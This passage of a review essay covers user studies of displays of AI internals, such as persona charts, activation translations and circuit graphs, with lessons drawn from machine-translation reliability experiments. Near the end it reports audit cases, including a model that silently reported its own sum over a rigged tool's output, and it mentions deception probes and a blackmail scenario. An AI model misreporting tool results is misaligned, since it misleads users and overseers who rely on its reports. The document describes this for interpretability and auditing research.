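Other research suggests that scores of this kind provide real but limited information about behavior. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model's activations point towards its usual helpful character. In a test on Qwen3-32B, the score from the first turn of a conversation correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the second, which means it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found that directions built from persona prompts for deception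 and sycophancy generalized to some extent across ten test datasets. Such a score is worth displaying as a warning, but it is too weakly related to behavior to serve as the correct answer when testing people.

### A chart that moves

A chatbot's character can change during a conversation, and a chart calculated from the system prompt alone can't show this. The same team ran a larger study of longer conversations, with 246 people. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, compared three displays:

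- *No chart*, only a list of traits with definitions.
- *A static chart*, calculated once from the system prompt.
- *A moving chart*, updated after every message. A panel below it traced one trait through the conversation, and a notice such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" named the trait that had just changed most.

The program took each new score from the last token of the user's message, so the moving chart was a forecast of the reply.

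Everyone completed a session without a chart and then a session with their assigned display. In each session they read a system prompt, rated the chatbot on six traits, chatted for ten minutes and rated it again. One system prompt described an ordinary assistant, and the other a bold character willing to role-play. The researchers measured each person's error as

error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²)

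with ratings and scores both running from −1 to 1. Someone who is 0.2 off on five traits and 1.4 off on the sixth has an error of 0.6, which was about typical without a chart.

| Comparison | Effect on error (Cohen's d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Either chart against none, predicting before the chat | −0.49 | < 0.001 |
| Either chart against none, judging after the chat | −0.36 | 0.008 |
| Moving chart against static, judging after the chat | −0.32 | 0.037 |

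Negative numbers mean smaller errors. If errors follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.36 means that about 64% of people with a chart did better than the average person without one. For judgments made after the chat, the researchers' main measure was the chatbot's average score over the whole conversation. When they compared those judgments with its final score alone, the moving chart was not significantly better than the static one. The charts helped mainly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores also changed more from message to message.

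People without a chart became more confident during the study that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), although their judgments were no better. People with a chart showed no such increase. The charts may have stopped confidence from rising, which is a more exact description than the researchers' claim that they tempered overconfidence. Even this is tentative, because the researchers report no direct test of whether the groups' changes differed.

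### Agreeing with the chart

The charts displayed the same kind of score that the researchers used as the correct answer. People made their predictions with the chart on screen beside the rating form, so the largest effect mostly shows that they could read the chart. Karny and colleagues call the prediction task primarily a comprehension check.

Judging the whole conversation was harder because people had to combine many readings into one rating. The researchers argue that this required a real mental model of the chatbot. But someone who watched the moving chart closely and ignored the chatbot's replies could have done well. An effect of about a third of a standard deviation is fairly small, given that people could see the answers throughout.

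The researchers describe a participant who asked the role-playing chatbot about making friends and getting into audiobook narration. This person looked at the moving chart but preferred to go by the text, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy. The researchers counted this as a serious error because the empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, though they agree that the replies read as supportive. If the replies were supportive, the chart could have led the participant to abandon a correct judgment.

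Another case supports the live scores. A participant with the static chart saw a mildly positive reading for empathy but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The live empathy score, which this participant could not see, had fallen to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings and stayed low.

In the baseline session, people's ratings after ten minutes of conversation were further from the scores than their predictions from the system prompt alone. The researchers conclude that reading a chatbot's replies does not help people understand its underlying behavior. But the result could also mean that the scores track behavior poorly, and that people moved away from them because they had seen how the chatbot behaved.

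Independent readers could help settle this by rating the replies without seeing any scores. Karny and colleagues would object that activations can reveal things the replies conceal, such as a decision to flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They may be right, but the hidden trait would then need a separate test. The closest the study comes is a simulation using messages written to bring out each trait. These messages changed the ordinary assistant's empathy score by 0.66 on average but its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the assistant did not flatter the user or the score failed to detect the flattery.

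### Why the follow-up found more

| | Neural Transparency | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 246 |
| Model | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Pairs of traits | 8 | 6 |
| Fit between score and intended level (R²) | 0.34–0.90 | 0.90 or more |
| System prompt | Written by the participant | One of two fixed prompts |
| When chart users made predictions | Before seeing the chart | With the chart on screen |
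| Main outcomes | Prompt revision, trust, confidence | Agreement with the scores |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the outcome they measured. The Neural Transparency study tested whether seeing the chart changed how people acted, and it did not. The follow-up tested whether people agreed with the scores. Its prompts were fixed, so it could not have found any effect on prompt revision. The two results are therefore compatible, because a chart can bring people's opinions closer to its scores without changing what they do.

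The follow-up was also better at detecting small effects. With groups of about 40, the earlier study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 or more, so it would probably have missed effects as small as the follow-up's. The baseline session also helped, because the researchers could adjust for how well each person did without a chart.

The scores themselves improved. The first toxicity and sycophancy scores fitted poorly, so the researchers collected more replies and used a stronger AI judge. Three people also rated a sample of 60 test prompts, and their ratings were within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale. The hallucination score, the weakest on the earlier chart, was dropped. This makes the remaining readings more trustworthy, but users now have no gauge for false statements, which may be the one they need most.

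### Letting people test a reading

Users of these charts cannot check the scores themselves. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets non-experts experiment on a model's activations. It shows a grid with a row for each token of a prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the words closest to the activation at that point, which are found with a technique called the logit lens. The user can drag a cell from one prompt onto another and see whether the answer changes. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". After the user drags in an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, it predicts "Paris", so that activation was enough to change the answer.

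A study of 61 people compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how language models work. The results were inconclusive on which tool taught people more. There was good evidence that PatchLens was more engaging, since 21 of its 32 users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 people in the other group. PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand.

In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, one student used only the logit lens to look for gender stereotypes in a model. The student gave it the pairs "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student had found something interesting but was unsure how to draw conclusions about the model in general, which would have taken many more prompts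 and a way to compare the results.

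## Experiments on telling readers how reliable a translation is

Someone who sends a machine translation in a language they can't read can't check it, much as people who saw charts of a chatbot's traits couldn't check the scores. Researchers have tested ways to help people who rely on such translations. Unlike with activations, a bilingual person can tell the researchers whether each translation was right.

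### Judging Spanish without knowing Spanish

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish and analysed the decisions of 72. Participants imagined passing official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour and judged whether each of 20 translated sentences was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer. Five bilingual annotators had already judged the same sentences, rating ten safe and ten unsafe by majority vote. Nine of the ten unsafe translations contained a planted critical error, such as an altered fact or a missing phrase.

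People first decided with only the English original and the Spanish translation in front of them. They then decided again with one of four aids, and 18 people used each aid:

- *Error highlights* colored the Spanish words that a quality-checking model suspected, with different colors for minor, major and critical errors.
- *A written assessment* gave an AI model's opinion of the translation in a few English sentences.
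- *A back-translation* showed what Google Translate produced when it turned the Spanish back into English.
- *A question-and-answer table* listed two or three questions about the original, with one answer from the original and one from the back-translation. Matching answers were orange and differing answers were blue, so "mild" beside "severe" would stand out.

| Aid | Correct decisions, before → after | Safe translations shared | Unsafe translations shared |
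|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% → 64.7% | 75.3% | 45.4% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% → 69.3% | 70.9% | 31.9% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% → 71.6% | 80.5% | 37.8% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% → 76.5% | 84.8% | 31.3% |

Before they had any aid, people shared 73% of the safe translations and 49% of the unsafe ones. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved their accuracy.

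The highlights failed because they marked words the participants could not read. One participant complained that the display "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean". Participants also rated the mental burden of highlights higher than that of the other aids, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with about 4 for each of the others.

The written assessment led people to correct 69 wrong decisions out of the 360 in its group, about as many as the back-translation (68) and the table (68). But it also led them to abandon 48 right decisions, compared with 26 for the back-translation and 28 for the table. An AI model's verdict is easy to follow whether or not it is correct, and one participant wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." The other two aids gave people English text to compare and let them reach their own verdict. Participants still gave all three aids the same average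 score for helpfulness, 4.39 out of 5.

Ki and colleagues conclude that the table was the best aid, but this is less certain than the finding that comparison helped. The people who used the table were already the most accurate before they saw it, and back-translation produced a slightly larger gain (11.3 percentage points against 10.6). The tests that compare the aids also seem to treat the 360 decisions in each group as independent, although they came from only 18 people. The table's lead over the written assessment could easily be chance, given the wider margins of error that the paper reports for each group's average.

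The design also favoured back-translation. The researchers planted the errors in good reference translations, then used Google Translate to turn the faulty Spanish into English. Because Google Translate had not made the errors, it had no particular tendency to undo them, so a changed fact would usually show up in the English. Even so, people with the best aid would have sent their neighbour about three in ten of the unsafe translations.

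### Confidence, quality and dangerous errors

Earlier experiments with back-translation had less encouraging results. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 English speakers wrote requests, such as a special request to a hotel, for web forms in Czech or Estonian. They could reword their English until they were satisfied with the result, and then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian judged the quality of the translations.

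Back-translation raised people's confidence by about 0.6 points but made no significant difference to quality. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14. Speed may also have affected confidence. One of the Czech systems was a faster, slightly less accurate imitation of another, and people were just as confident in its translations as in the other's.

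This is partly because these participants had to repair the translation, which is harder than deciding whether to share a sentence. A back-translation may reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. In one person's sentence about teaching a son English, the system translated "English" as the Czech word for "Englishman". Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it, but that solution is hard to guess without knowing why the system made the mistake. The translations were also good on the whole, averaging 4.2 out of 5, so some of the extra confidence was probably justified.

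Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested how physicians make a higher-stakes decision, whether to give a patient a machine translation. They showed 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided on each translation first without help and then with either a back-translation or an automatic quality checker's rating of whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the original meaning.

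The researchers gave more weight to confident decisions:

confidence-weighted accuracy = average of (+ confidence/5 for a right decision, − confidence/5 for a wrong one)

A physician who is right with a confidence of 5 and then wrong with a confidence of 3 scores 1 and −0.6, for an average of 0.2, or 20 on the paper's scale. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality labels and from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, which was not a significant change for back-translation.

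Physicians with back-translation were much better at catching the errors that could hurt someone, which the averages obscure. They correctly withheld a mistranslation of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" 91% of the time, compared with 37% for physicians with the labels. For a mistranslated instruction about two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. But only 31% of physicians with back-translation caught a mistranslated warning against taking ibuprofen and similar painkillers.

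Much of this was due to the labels. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the translations to carry a moderate or greater risk of harm, and the quality checker rated seven of those nine as keeping all or most of the meaning. A translation can keep most of the meaning and still get the dose wrong. The labels did better overall because they reassured people about translations that were fine. Physicians were also more confident about using the labels at work (2.6 out of 5, against 1.6 for back-translation), even though the labels let more dangerous errors through.

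The three experiments are more consistent than they appear from their headline results. Back-translation helps people notice large changes of meaning, and most of the unsafe sentences in the Spanish experiment contained such changes. It is less useful for small faults, or when the reader has to fix the problem.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), another experiment with people judging imperfect translations, found that those who did not know both languages relied on the output too much, but not because they were very confident in it. The paper attributes this to their having no strategy for evaluating a translation or deciding how to use it. If that is right, a confidence number alone won't help much, because it doesn't give readers such a strategy. The experiment also found that experiencing the effects of errors made people reconsider how much to rely on translations in future.

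### Words, percentages and counts

The largest recent experiment on confidence labels found that they had little influence. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some versions of the answer were wrong. Some people saw no reliability information, while others saw a source icon or a signal of high or low confidence, such as a word label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, or a sentence like "Plant experts agree" next to source icons.

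High confidence raised people's ratings of the answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, and the format did not significantly affect it. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, so the signals could not have helped anyone judge it. The experiment measures how much a confidence signal sways people. A shift of 0.15 points is small for signals as far apart as 85% and 30%, which suggests that most people relied on the text of the answer.

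People then learned whether the answer was right. On average, their trust fell by 0.57 points if they had seen high confidence and by 0.41 points if they had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that designers lean towards conservative signals. That would reduce disappointment when an answer is wrong, but a signal that understates the system's accuracy also makes people spend time checking answers that are right.

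Their interviews with eight AI users point to a more basic problem. Most preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, but they disagreed about what the percentages measured. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was correct, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so users didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. A percentage beside a translated activation would have even more possible meanings.

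Expressing uncertainty in words avoids false precision, but the effect varies with the wording. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed how much people trusted and relied on an AI system, and small changes in phrasing mattered a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically fail to express uncertainty, which can lead people to rely too much on wrong answers.

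Models and readers may attach different probabilities to a word such as "likely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared how people and language models interpret such words. The models ranked the words in much the same order as people do but gave them higher probabilities. For example, if a model writes "likely" to express 80% and a reader takes the word to mean 70%, the reader will underestimate the probability the model expressed. Larger models did not reliably do better, and neither did models that had to explain their answers. A display should therefore not let the verbaliser choose the hedging words. Instead, a program can convert a measured score into one of a few fixed phrases, and the designer can test beforehand how readers understand them.

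A count such as "15 of 20 samples" lets readers see what the system counted. A related format, the quantile dot plot, divides a forecast into, say, 20 equally likely outcomes and draws each as a dot above its value. Designers have used it for forecasts such as bus arrival times. The dots suit claims about quantities. If an activation oracle answered the archivist's question about the footbridge 20 times, the display could stack 11 dots above 1907 and 9 above 1911, and the archivist would see at once that the answers were split. The dots are less useful for a claim that is either true or false, such as whether the model recalled a newspaper report, because the plot could have only two stacks.

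### Pointing to the doubtful detail

A long text also raises the question of where to put the warning. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of marking AI-written background material, such as biographies and scientific explanations. The simpler version labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens picked out specific doubtful details, ranked them, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. Eighteen people used both versions, each with a different text. They had to make exactly five checks on each text before handing it to an imaginary teammate.

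| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on something that was not wrong (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Minutes to finish | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.8 | 3.6 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in correct judgments. U-Lens clearly helped people decide what to check, but it's uncertain whether it also helped them reach the right verdict. A gain of ten points would matter, but 18 people were too few to establish it. The study can't separate the effects of the ranking, the explanations and the finer marking, since U-Lens added all three at once.

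Thirteen participants said that U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. Readers of a translated activation need this help because an invented newspaper report looks as believable as a real one. But six people worried about losing the sense of the whole text, and one of them admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. An unmarked sentence can look approved even if the system has merely failed to detect a problem in it.

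### How far the comparison with activations goes

All three back-translation experiments tested what Zouhar and colleagues call outbound translation, where people understand the original but not the translation. Someone reading a translated activation has the opposite problem, because the translation is in plain English and the original is a list of numbers. We therefore can't assume that the results apply to translated activations.

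The reversal should make highlights more useful. They failed in the Spanish experiment because participants could not read the highlighted words, but English readers can read a highlighted phrase in an English description of an activation. Back-translation helped people because they could compare two English texts, but Ki and colleagues note that it would no longer be suitable for readers who know only the language of the translation.

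An NLA's reconstructor turns the text back into an activation, much as a back-translator turns a translation back into the source language. Each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so the reader can't compare the new one with the original, and a program has to compare them and report a score. That score is closer to the quality labels in the physicians' experiment than to a back-translation, and those labels were weakest on the dangerous errors.

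Back-translation can hide a mistake if translating back happens to undo it. With two independent systems this is a matter of luck, but researchers train an NLA's reconstructor on its own verbaliser's text, so it can learn to undo that verbaliser's mistakes. The NLA that Zhang and Turner started on false descriptions shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't require true text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that a few true fragments might be enough to rebuild most of the activation, particularly the final part of each description, which quotes the latest token. When Zhang and Turner started an NLA on only that part, its score (FVE) still reached 0.67, against 0.70 for the normal version.

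A designer could try to make the round trip readable by having the verbaliser also describe the rebuilt activation. The reader could then compare two English texts, as in the Spanish experiment. But the same model would have written both, so if it tends to invent newspaper reports, they could easily appear in both. Agreement between the texts would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy, although a disagreement might be worth a warning.

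The question-and-answer table is easier to adapt. A program could ask what the text is about, who appears in it and which dates it mentions, then answer once from the conversation and once from the translated activation. Mismatches would expose many invented details. But unlike in an ordinary translation, an added detail may be correct, because an activation can contain something that is not in the text yet. In the couplet about the carrot, the table would have colored "rabbit" blue as a mismatch, even though it was the most valuable word in the translation, so the color would have to mean "not in the text" instead of "wrong".

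There is also no bilingual person who can settle a dispute about what a model was planning or believed by reading both the original and the translation. Such disputes are hard to settle even with ordinary languages. The five annotators of the Spanish sentences agreed only moderately, and the physicians who rated the Chinese translations had to meet to resolve their differences over clinical risk, although both groups could read both languages.

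Šekrst and Geld draw a useful comparison with psychology experiments on "choice blindness". People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking why. Many people did not notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. These explanations were worded much like explanations of real choices. The researchers knew which explanations were wrong only because they had recorded the original choice, and a translated activation usually comes with no such record.

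No published experiment appears to have tested whether confidence marks on translated activations improve people's judgment. TalkTuner came fairly close by showing a percentage beside each guess about the user, but Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of the percentage. The calibration tests on activation oracles involved no readers. Any design for such a display therefore has to draw on experiments with other material.

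### A display for the archivist

Take the translation that the archivist saw beside the answer about the footbridge: "weighing 1907 against 1911; recalls a newspaper report of the opening". A display for someone with no technical training could break this into separate lines:

| Part | What the archivist would see |
|---|---|
| Scope | "This describes what the AI may have been processing. It can't tell you whether 1907 is right." |
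| Theme | "The opening date of a footbridge. This matches your question." |
| Detail | "1907 and 1911: also found at 7 of the 9 previous points." |
| Detail | "A newspaper report: found only here, and not in your question. Nobody has confirmed this." |
| Confidence | "Asked which year the AI favoured, a second system said 1907 in 15 of 20 tries." |
| Next step | "To check the date itself, look for a record of the opening." |

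The theme and the details need separate lines because their reliability differs. According to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 64% of the time on the theme of a text, 28% on named people and things, and 24% on finer details. The display could state once, above the details, that about one in four is right. The count of nearby repetitions can then help the archivist judge which ones are right, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims were more often true.

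Those percentages apply only to claims about the text. The newspaper line is a claim about what the model recalled. Nobody knows the error rate for such claims, so the line gets a plain statement instead of a number. Every detail has a status, including the ones that look fine, so that the archivist doesn't mistake an unmarked line for an approved one.

The word "confidence" appears in the table but not on the archivist's screen. People attach many meanings to it, so a line reporting who answered what, and how many times, is safer. That line comes from a separate activation oracle, not from the NLA's own score.

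Some of these parts have more evidence behind them than others. Researchers have measured the accuracy of themes and details, and the value of repetition, but only on the translations themselves. Agreement between samples was a fairly good guide in the secret-word game, but only for single words. The match with the question is based on the question-and-answer table, which helped people judge Spanish translations. The suggested next step and the separate marks for doubtful details come from U-Lens, which helped people choose what to check in ordinary AI-written text. Nobody seems to have tested the scope note, although the interviews by Warren and colleagues are a good reason to include one. The combination is also untested, and six lines about one activation may be more than a busy person will read. Eight of the 18 people who used U-Lens found its explanations too long or repetitive.

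Another practical difficulty is that a second model would have to decide which claims are themes and which are details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar job and found it generally reliable, though it put some claims in the wrong category. A detail wrongly placed on the theme line would look more trustworthy than it should.

The models with secret words could partly make up for the lack of a bilingual, because their builders know each model's word. Researchers could show people true and false claims about the word, with either the plain translation or the marked display, and count how many claims of each kind they accept. A third group could see the same display with the marks shuffled at random. If that group did as well as the others, the marks would not be helping. The groups would need to be larger than in the Spanish experiment. An 80% chance of detecting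 a ten-point difference between two displays would require about 43 people per group, if each person judged 20 claims and people varied as much as those who used the question-and-answer table.

Such an experiment could show whether readers use the marks sensibly, but only for claims about what the builders had hidden.

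## Existing tools and reports from their use

People already use displays of AI reasoning, but these lack reliability marks like those in the archivist's display. Chatbot users see reasoning summaries, and researchers explore activations and features on public websites. Anthropic has published accounts of what its staff learned from translations while checking new models before release.

### Who the tools are for

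Huang and colleagues sort interfaces to model internals along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What can the user do? | Inspect, steer, edit |
| Target | Which internals does the interface open up? | Activations, components, circuits, parameters |
| Referent | What do those internals stand for? | A concept, a computation, information about the user, a behavior |
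| Purpose | What is the user trying to achieve? | Understanding the mechanism, sensemaking, decision support, auditing, control |

Steering shifts the model's behavior by an adjustable amount, while editing makes one precise change. Components are parts of the network, and a circuit is a small set of connected components that produces a behavior. Parameters are the numbers the model learned in training. Sensemaking means using what a model has learned to understand something else, such as Shakespeare's style.

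Choosing one option from each row gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 240 possible designs, minus 20 because steering does not work on parameters. The eleven interfaces that Huang and colleagues compare cover little of this range. Eight work on activations and none on parameters. Only TalkTuner and the two personality charts by Karny and colleagues are for lay users. Those two charts are also the only interfaces meant to support decisions, so none of the eight expert tools is designed to help someone decide how far to trust an answer. These proportions are a rough guide because the eleven interfaces are examples, not a full census.

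Huang and colleagues also warn that describing what a model "believes" or "wants" in a translation encourages readers to see intentions in what may be statistical structure. They suggest using the language of computation instead, but leave open whether this would change how people think about the model. Current tools mostly don't follow this advice. For example, the first screen of the best-known viewer for translations invites visitors to "analyze the model's thoughts".

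### What commercial products show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the raw reasoning of their commercial models and offer developers an optional summary instead. Developers choose what to display, so the same model can have a "thinking" panel in one app and none in another.

By default, Anthropic's newer models omit even the summary, mainly so that the answer starts sooner. A beta setting returns only the short progress updates that some models write between tool calls, such as a note that the model has found a bug and is about to edit a file. Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may also fail, because several recent Claude models can refuse such requests.

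OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, says developers get a summary of the model's reasoning only if they request one, and some must first verify their organisation. In the guide's example, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary describes Paris as a well-known fact, then covers the option of adding a hint of the city's charm and the decision to answer directly. Almost all of it is about how to phrase the reply, so a reader has very little to check.

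OpenAI does report how many reasoning tokens the model used, such as 1,024 in another of the guide's examples. A product could easily print this number beside the summary. A reader who knew that three sentences summarized 1,000 tokens would be less likely to mistake the summary for the full reasoning.

Anthropic's documentation gives only the prevention of misuse as a reason for withholding the raw text. Any developer can read the traces of gpt-oss, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show them to end users, because they might contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions. The software developer Armin Ronacher adds that the traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep them out of users' normal view. These are fair reasons for leaving raw traces out of an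 everyday chat window, but they are less persuasive for withholding them from an auditor, who needs the original to check the summary.

Readers also can't count on a summary remaining available. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user of the company's coding tool complained that the summaries had disappeared and found no announcement of this in the release history. One forum post is weak evidence of how common the problem was.

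### The NLA viewer

Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the internals of AI models, hosts a viewer for translations and another for tracing features.

The NLA viewer, which Anthropic released in collaboration with the site, opens with a choice of two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. A row of demos with names such as "Planning Poetry", "Secret Word" and "Inferring Country" appears above an empty chat. The user loads a demo or starts a conversation, and can choose tokens by hand or let the program choose them. The translations appear in a panel that is blank at first. Each translation usually has three paragraphs, two about the wider context and one about the token itself.

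Users can also edit either side of the conversation. In the example from Neuronpedia's May 2026 announcement of its collaboration with Anthropic, the user changes "cat" to "dog" in the model's reply and then translates the new word. This gives people without programming skills a simple way to test a translation. If a claim still appears in the translation after an edit that should have removed it, the claim is suspect.

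The viewer suits short passages. By default, researchers who use it through a program can make 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, for a maximum of 1,920 tokens an hour. At that rate, a 15,000-token reasoning trace would take almost eight hours.

The only reliability information on the first screen is a fixed line warning that NLAs "can produce unexpected or incorrect explanations", with a link to a list of limitations. This warning is too mild for these two models, since Lek and colleagues found that 76% of the claims from each model's released NLA were contradicted or unsupported by the text. The announcement more frankly describes confabulation as a significant shortcoming, and it includes a request to outside researchers for reliable tests that are hard to game.

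Fraser-Taliente and colleagues include a more informative display in their article. For one passage about Korean history, a table lists every claim in the translation. It shows an AI judge's verdict on each claim, how specific the claim is, how many translations of earlier tokens also included it, and how much worse the rebuilt activation became without it. The repetition counts would be a sensible first addition to the public viewer.

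Outside users have begun to study the translations in bulk. *Some observations about NLA explanations* used the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B to translate 40,000 random tokens, half from ordinary text and half from chats, then rebuilt the activations to see which kinds of token had the largest errors. A viewer could use such results to warn people about tokens that the NLA handles badly, although a translation with a small error could still be false.

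### The circuit tracer

The second tool, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, shows which features led a model to its next word. It opens with a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and a ready-made graph for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how the underlying program builds such a graph. The program breaks the computation into features using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a layer instead of rebuilding the layer's activation. The program then calculates how much each feature directly contributes to later features and to the most likely next words. The full graph is too dense to read, so the program removes the features and links with the least influence, and the user can adjust how many remain.

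The screen has four panes. One shows the whole graph. When the user clicks a feature, another pane shows the features that most affect it and those it most affects, and a third shows the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more or less likely. The user can pin important features to the last pane and combine similar ones into a group, such as "Texas".

An AI model writes the short labels that appear when the user hovers over a feature. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives examples of how they can go wrong. An older method labelled one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while a newer method, using the words the feature promoted, labelled it "cities". With the older method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled another feature "citation numbers", when the feature predicted that the next token would be 8. Lin acknowledges that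 labels still often fail.

Someone who doubts a feature's label can click through to the example texts and check the label against them. The NLA viewer has no equivalent layer, because a translation has only the activation beneath it. Researchers can also test labels on new material. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method that writes extra prompts about a concept, measures how each feature responds, and then groups the features.

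Users can test a whole explanation by steering. For the Dallas prompt, the hypothesis is that the model reaches Austin by way of Texas, which researchers had earlier tested on Claude Haiku 3.5. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), Lin reports that suppressing the "capital" features made the model answer "Texas", while suppressing the "Texas" features made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento", as in the Haiku experiment. Lin calls the first two results strong evidence for the hypothesis but not proof.

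The graph also shows some of its own gaps. Where the transcoders fail to reproduce part of the computation, the program adds an "error node", and a reader can see how much of the answer flows through these nodes. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other organisations, reports that error nodes are often so common that they block the trace.

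The graph has other gaps that it does not mark, and a reader who sees the error nodes could easily assume that they account for everything missing. The program takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step, so the graph often leaves out the features that determined this. Each graph also explains only one prompt. It can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not, directly, how it adds in general.

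Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025 and more than 7,000 by August. These counts reflect interest in the tool but don't measure whether people read the graphs correctly. The graphs are also far too small for a reasoning trace. In August 2025, prompts for Qwen3-4B, the only reasoning model Lin mentions, were limited to 64 tokens, and users already needed a button to spread out graphs of more than 16 tokens.

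### Replies in the wrong language

The most detailed reports of how translations have been used come from Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6. One report explains why early versions of the model answered some English prompts in Russian or another language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated a model's activations from a conversation that had ended in Russian. The translations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, which would have been an obvious explanation. They also described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

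They then counted the languages named in the translations for five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the translations well before the model wrote anything in it, while other foreign languages were almost absent. The NLA was therefore not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

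The researchers suspected the training data because the references were persistent and often came before any plausible cue. Translated prompts paired with untranslated replies would train a model to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found such pairs in the data.

The discovery supports the explanation well, although the most direct test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the problem disappeared. It is less clear how much the translations contributed. They may have made the search quicker or better focused, but an auditor might have looked there anyway, as an older Claude model usually did in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues.

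### The tool that returned 492

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a simple sum by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. It had been told that the user could not see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately.

Someone who checked the sum would have found no error. The model had misreported what the tool returned, and the rigged output was enough to show this without any translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the translations to look for a cause, and these suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that figure instead of using the tool's result.

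The researchers checked this explanation with a second method, an attribution graph like those the circuit tracer draws, and it confirmed the main points. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. The model's final answer drew on both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

The translations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's answer. The researchers concluded that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph does not test this conclusion, which depends on the translations of earlier tokens not mentioning deception. Translations can miss things, as they did in the blackmail scenario.

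### How the auditors read translations

The two investigations followed much the same routine. The researchers looked for themes and repeated claims in the translations, and checked any claims about the conversation against the conversation itself. Then they looked for confirmation that didn't come from an NLA, using an edited prompt, the training data or an attribution graph. Anthropic gives general readers similar advice.

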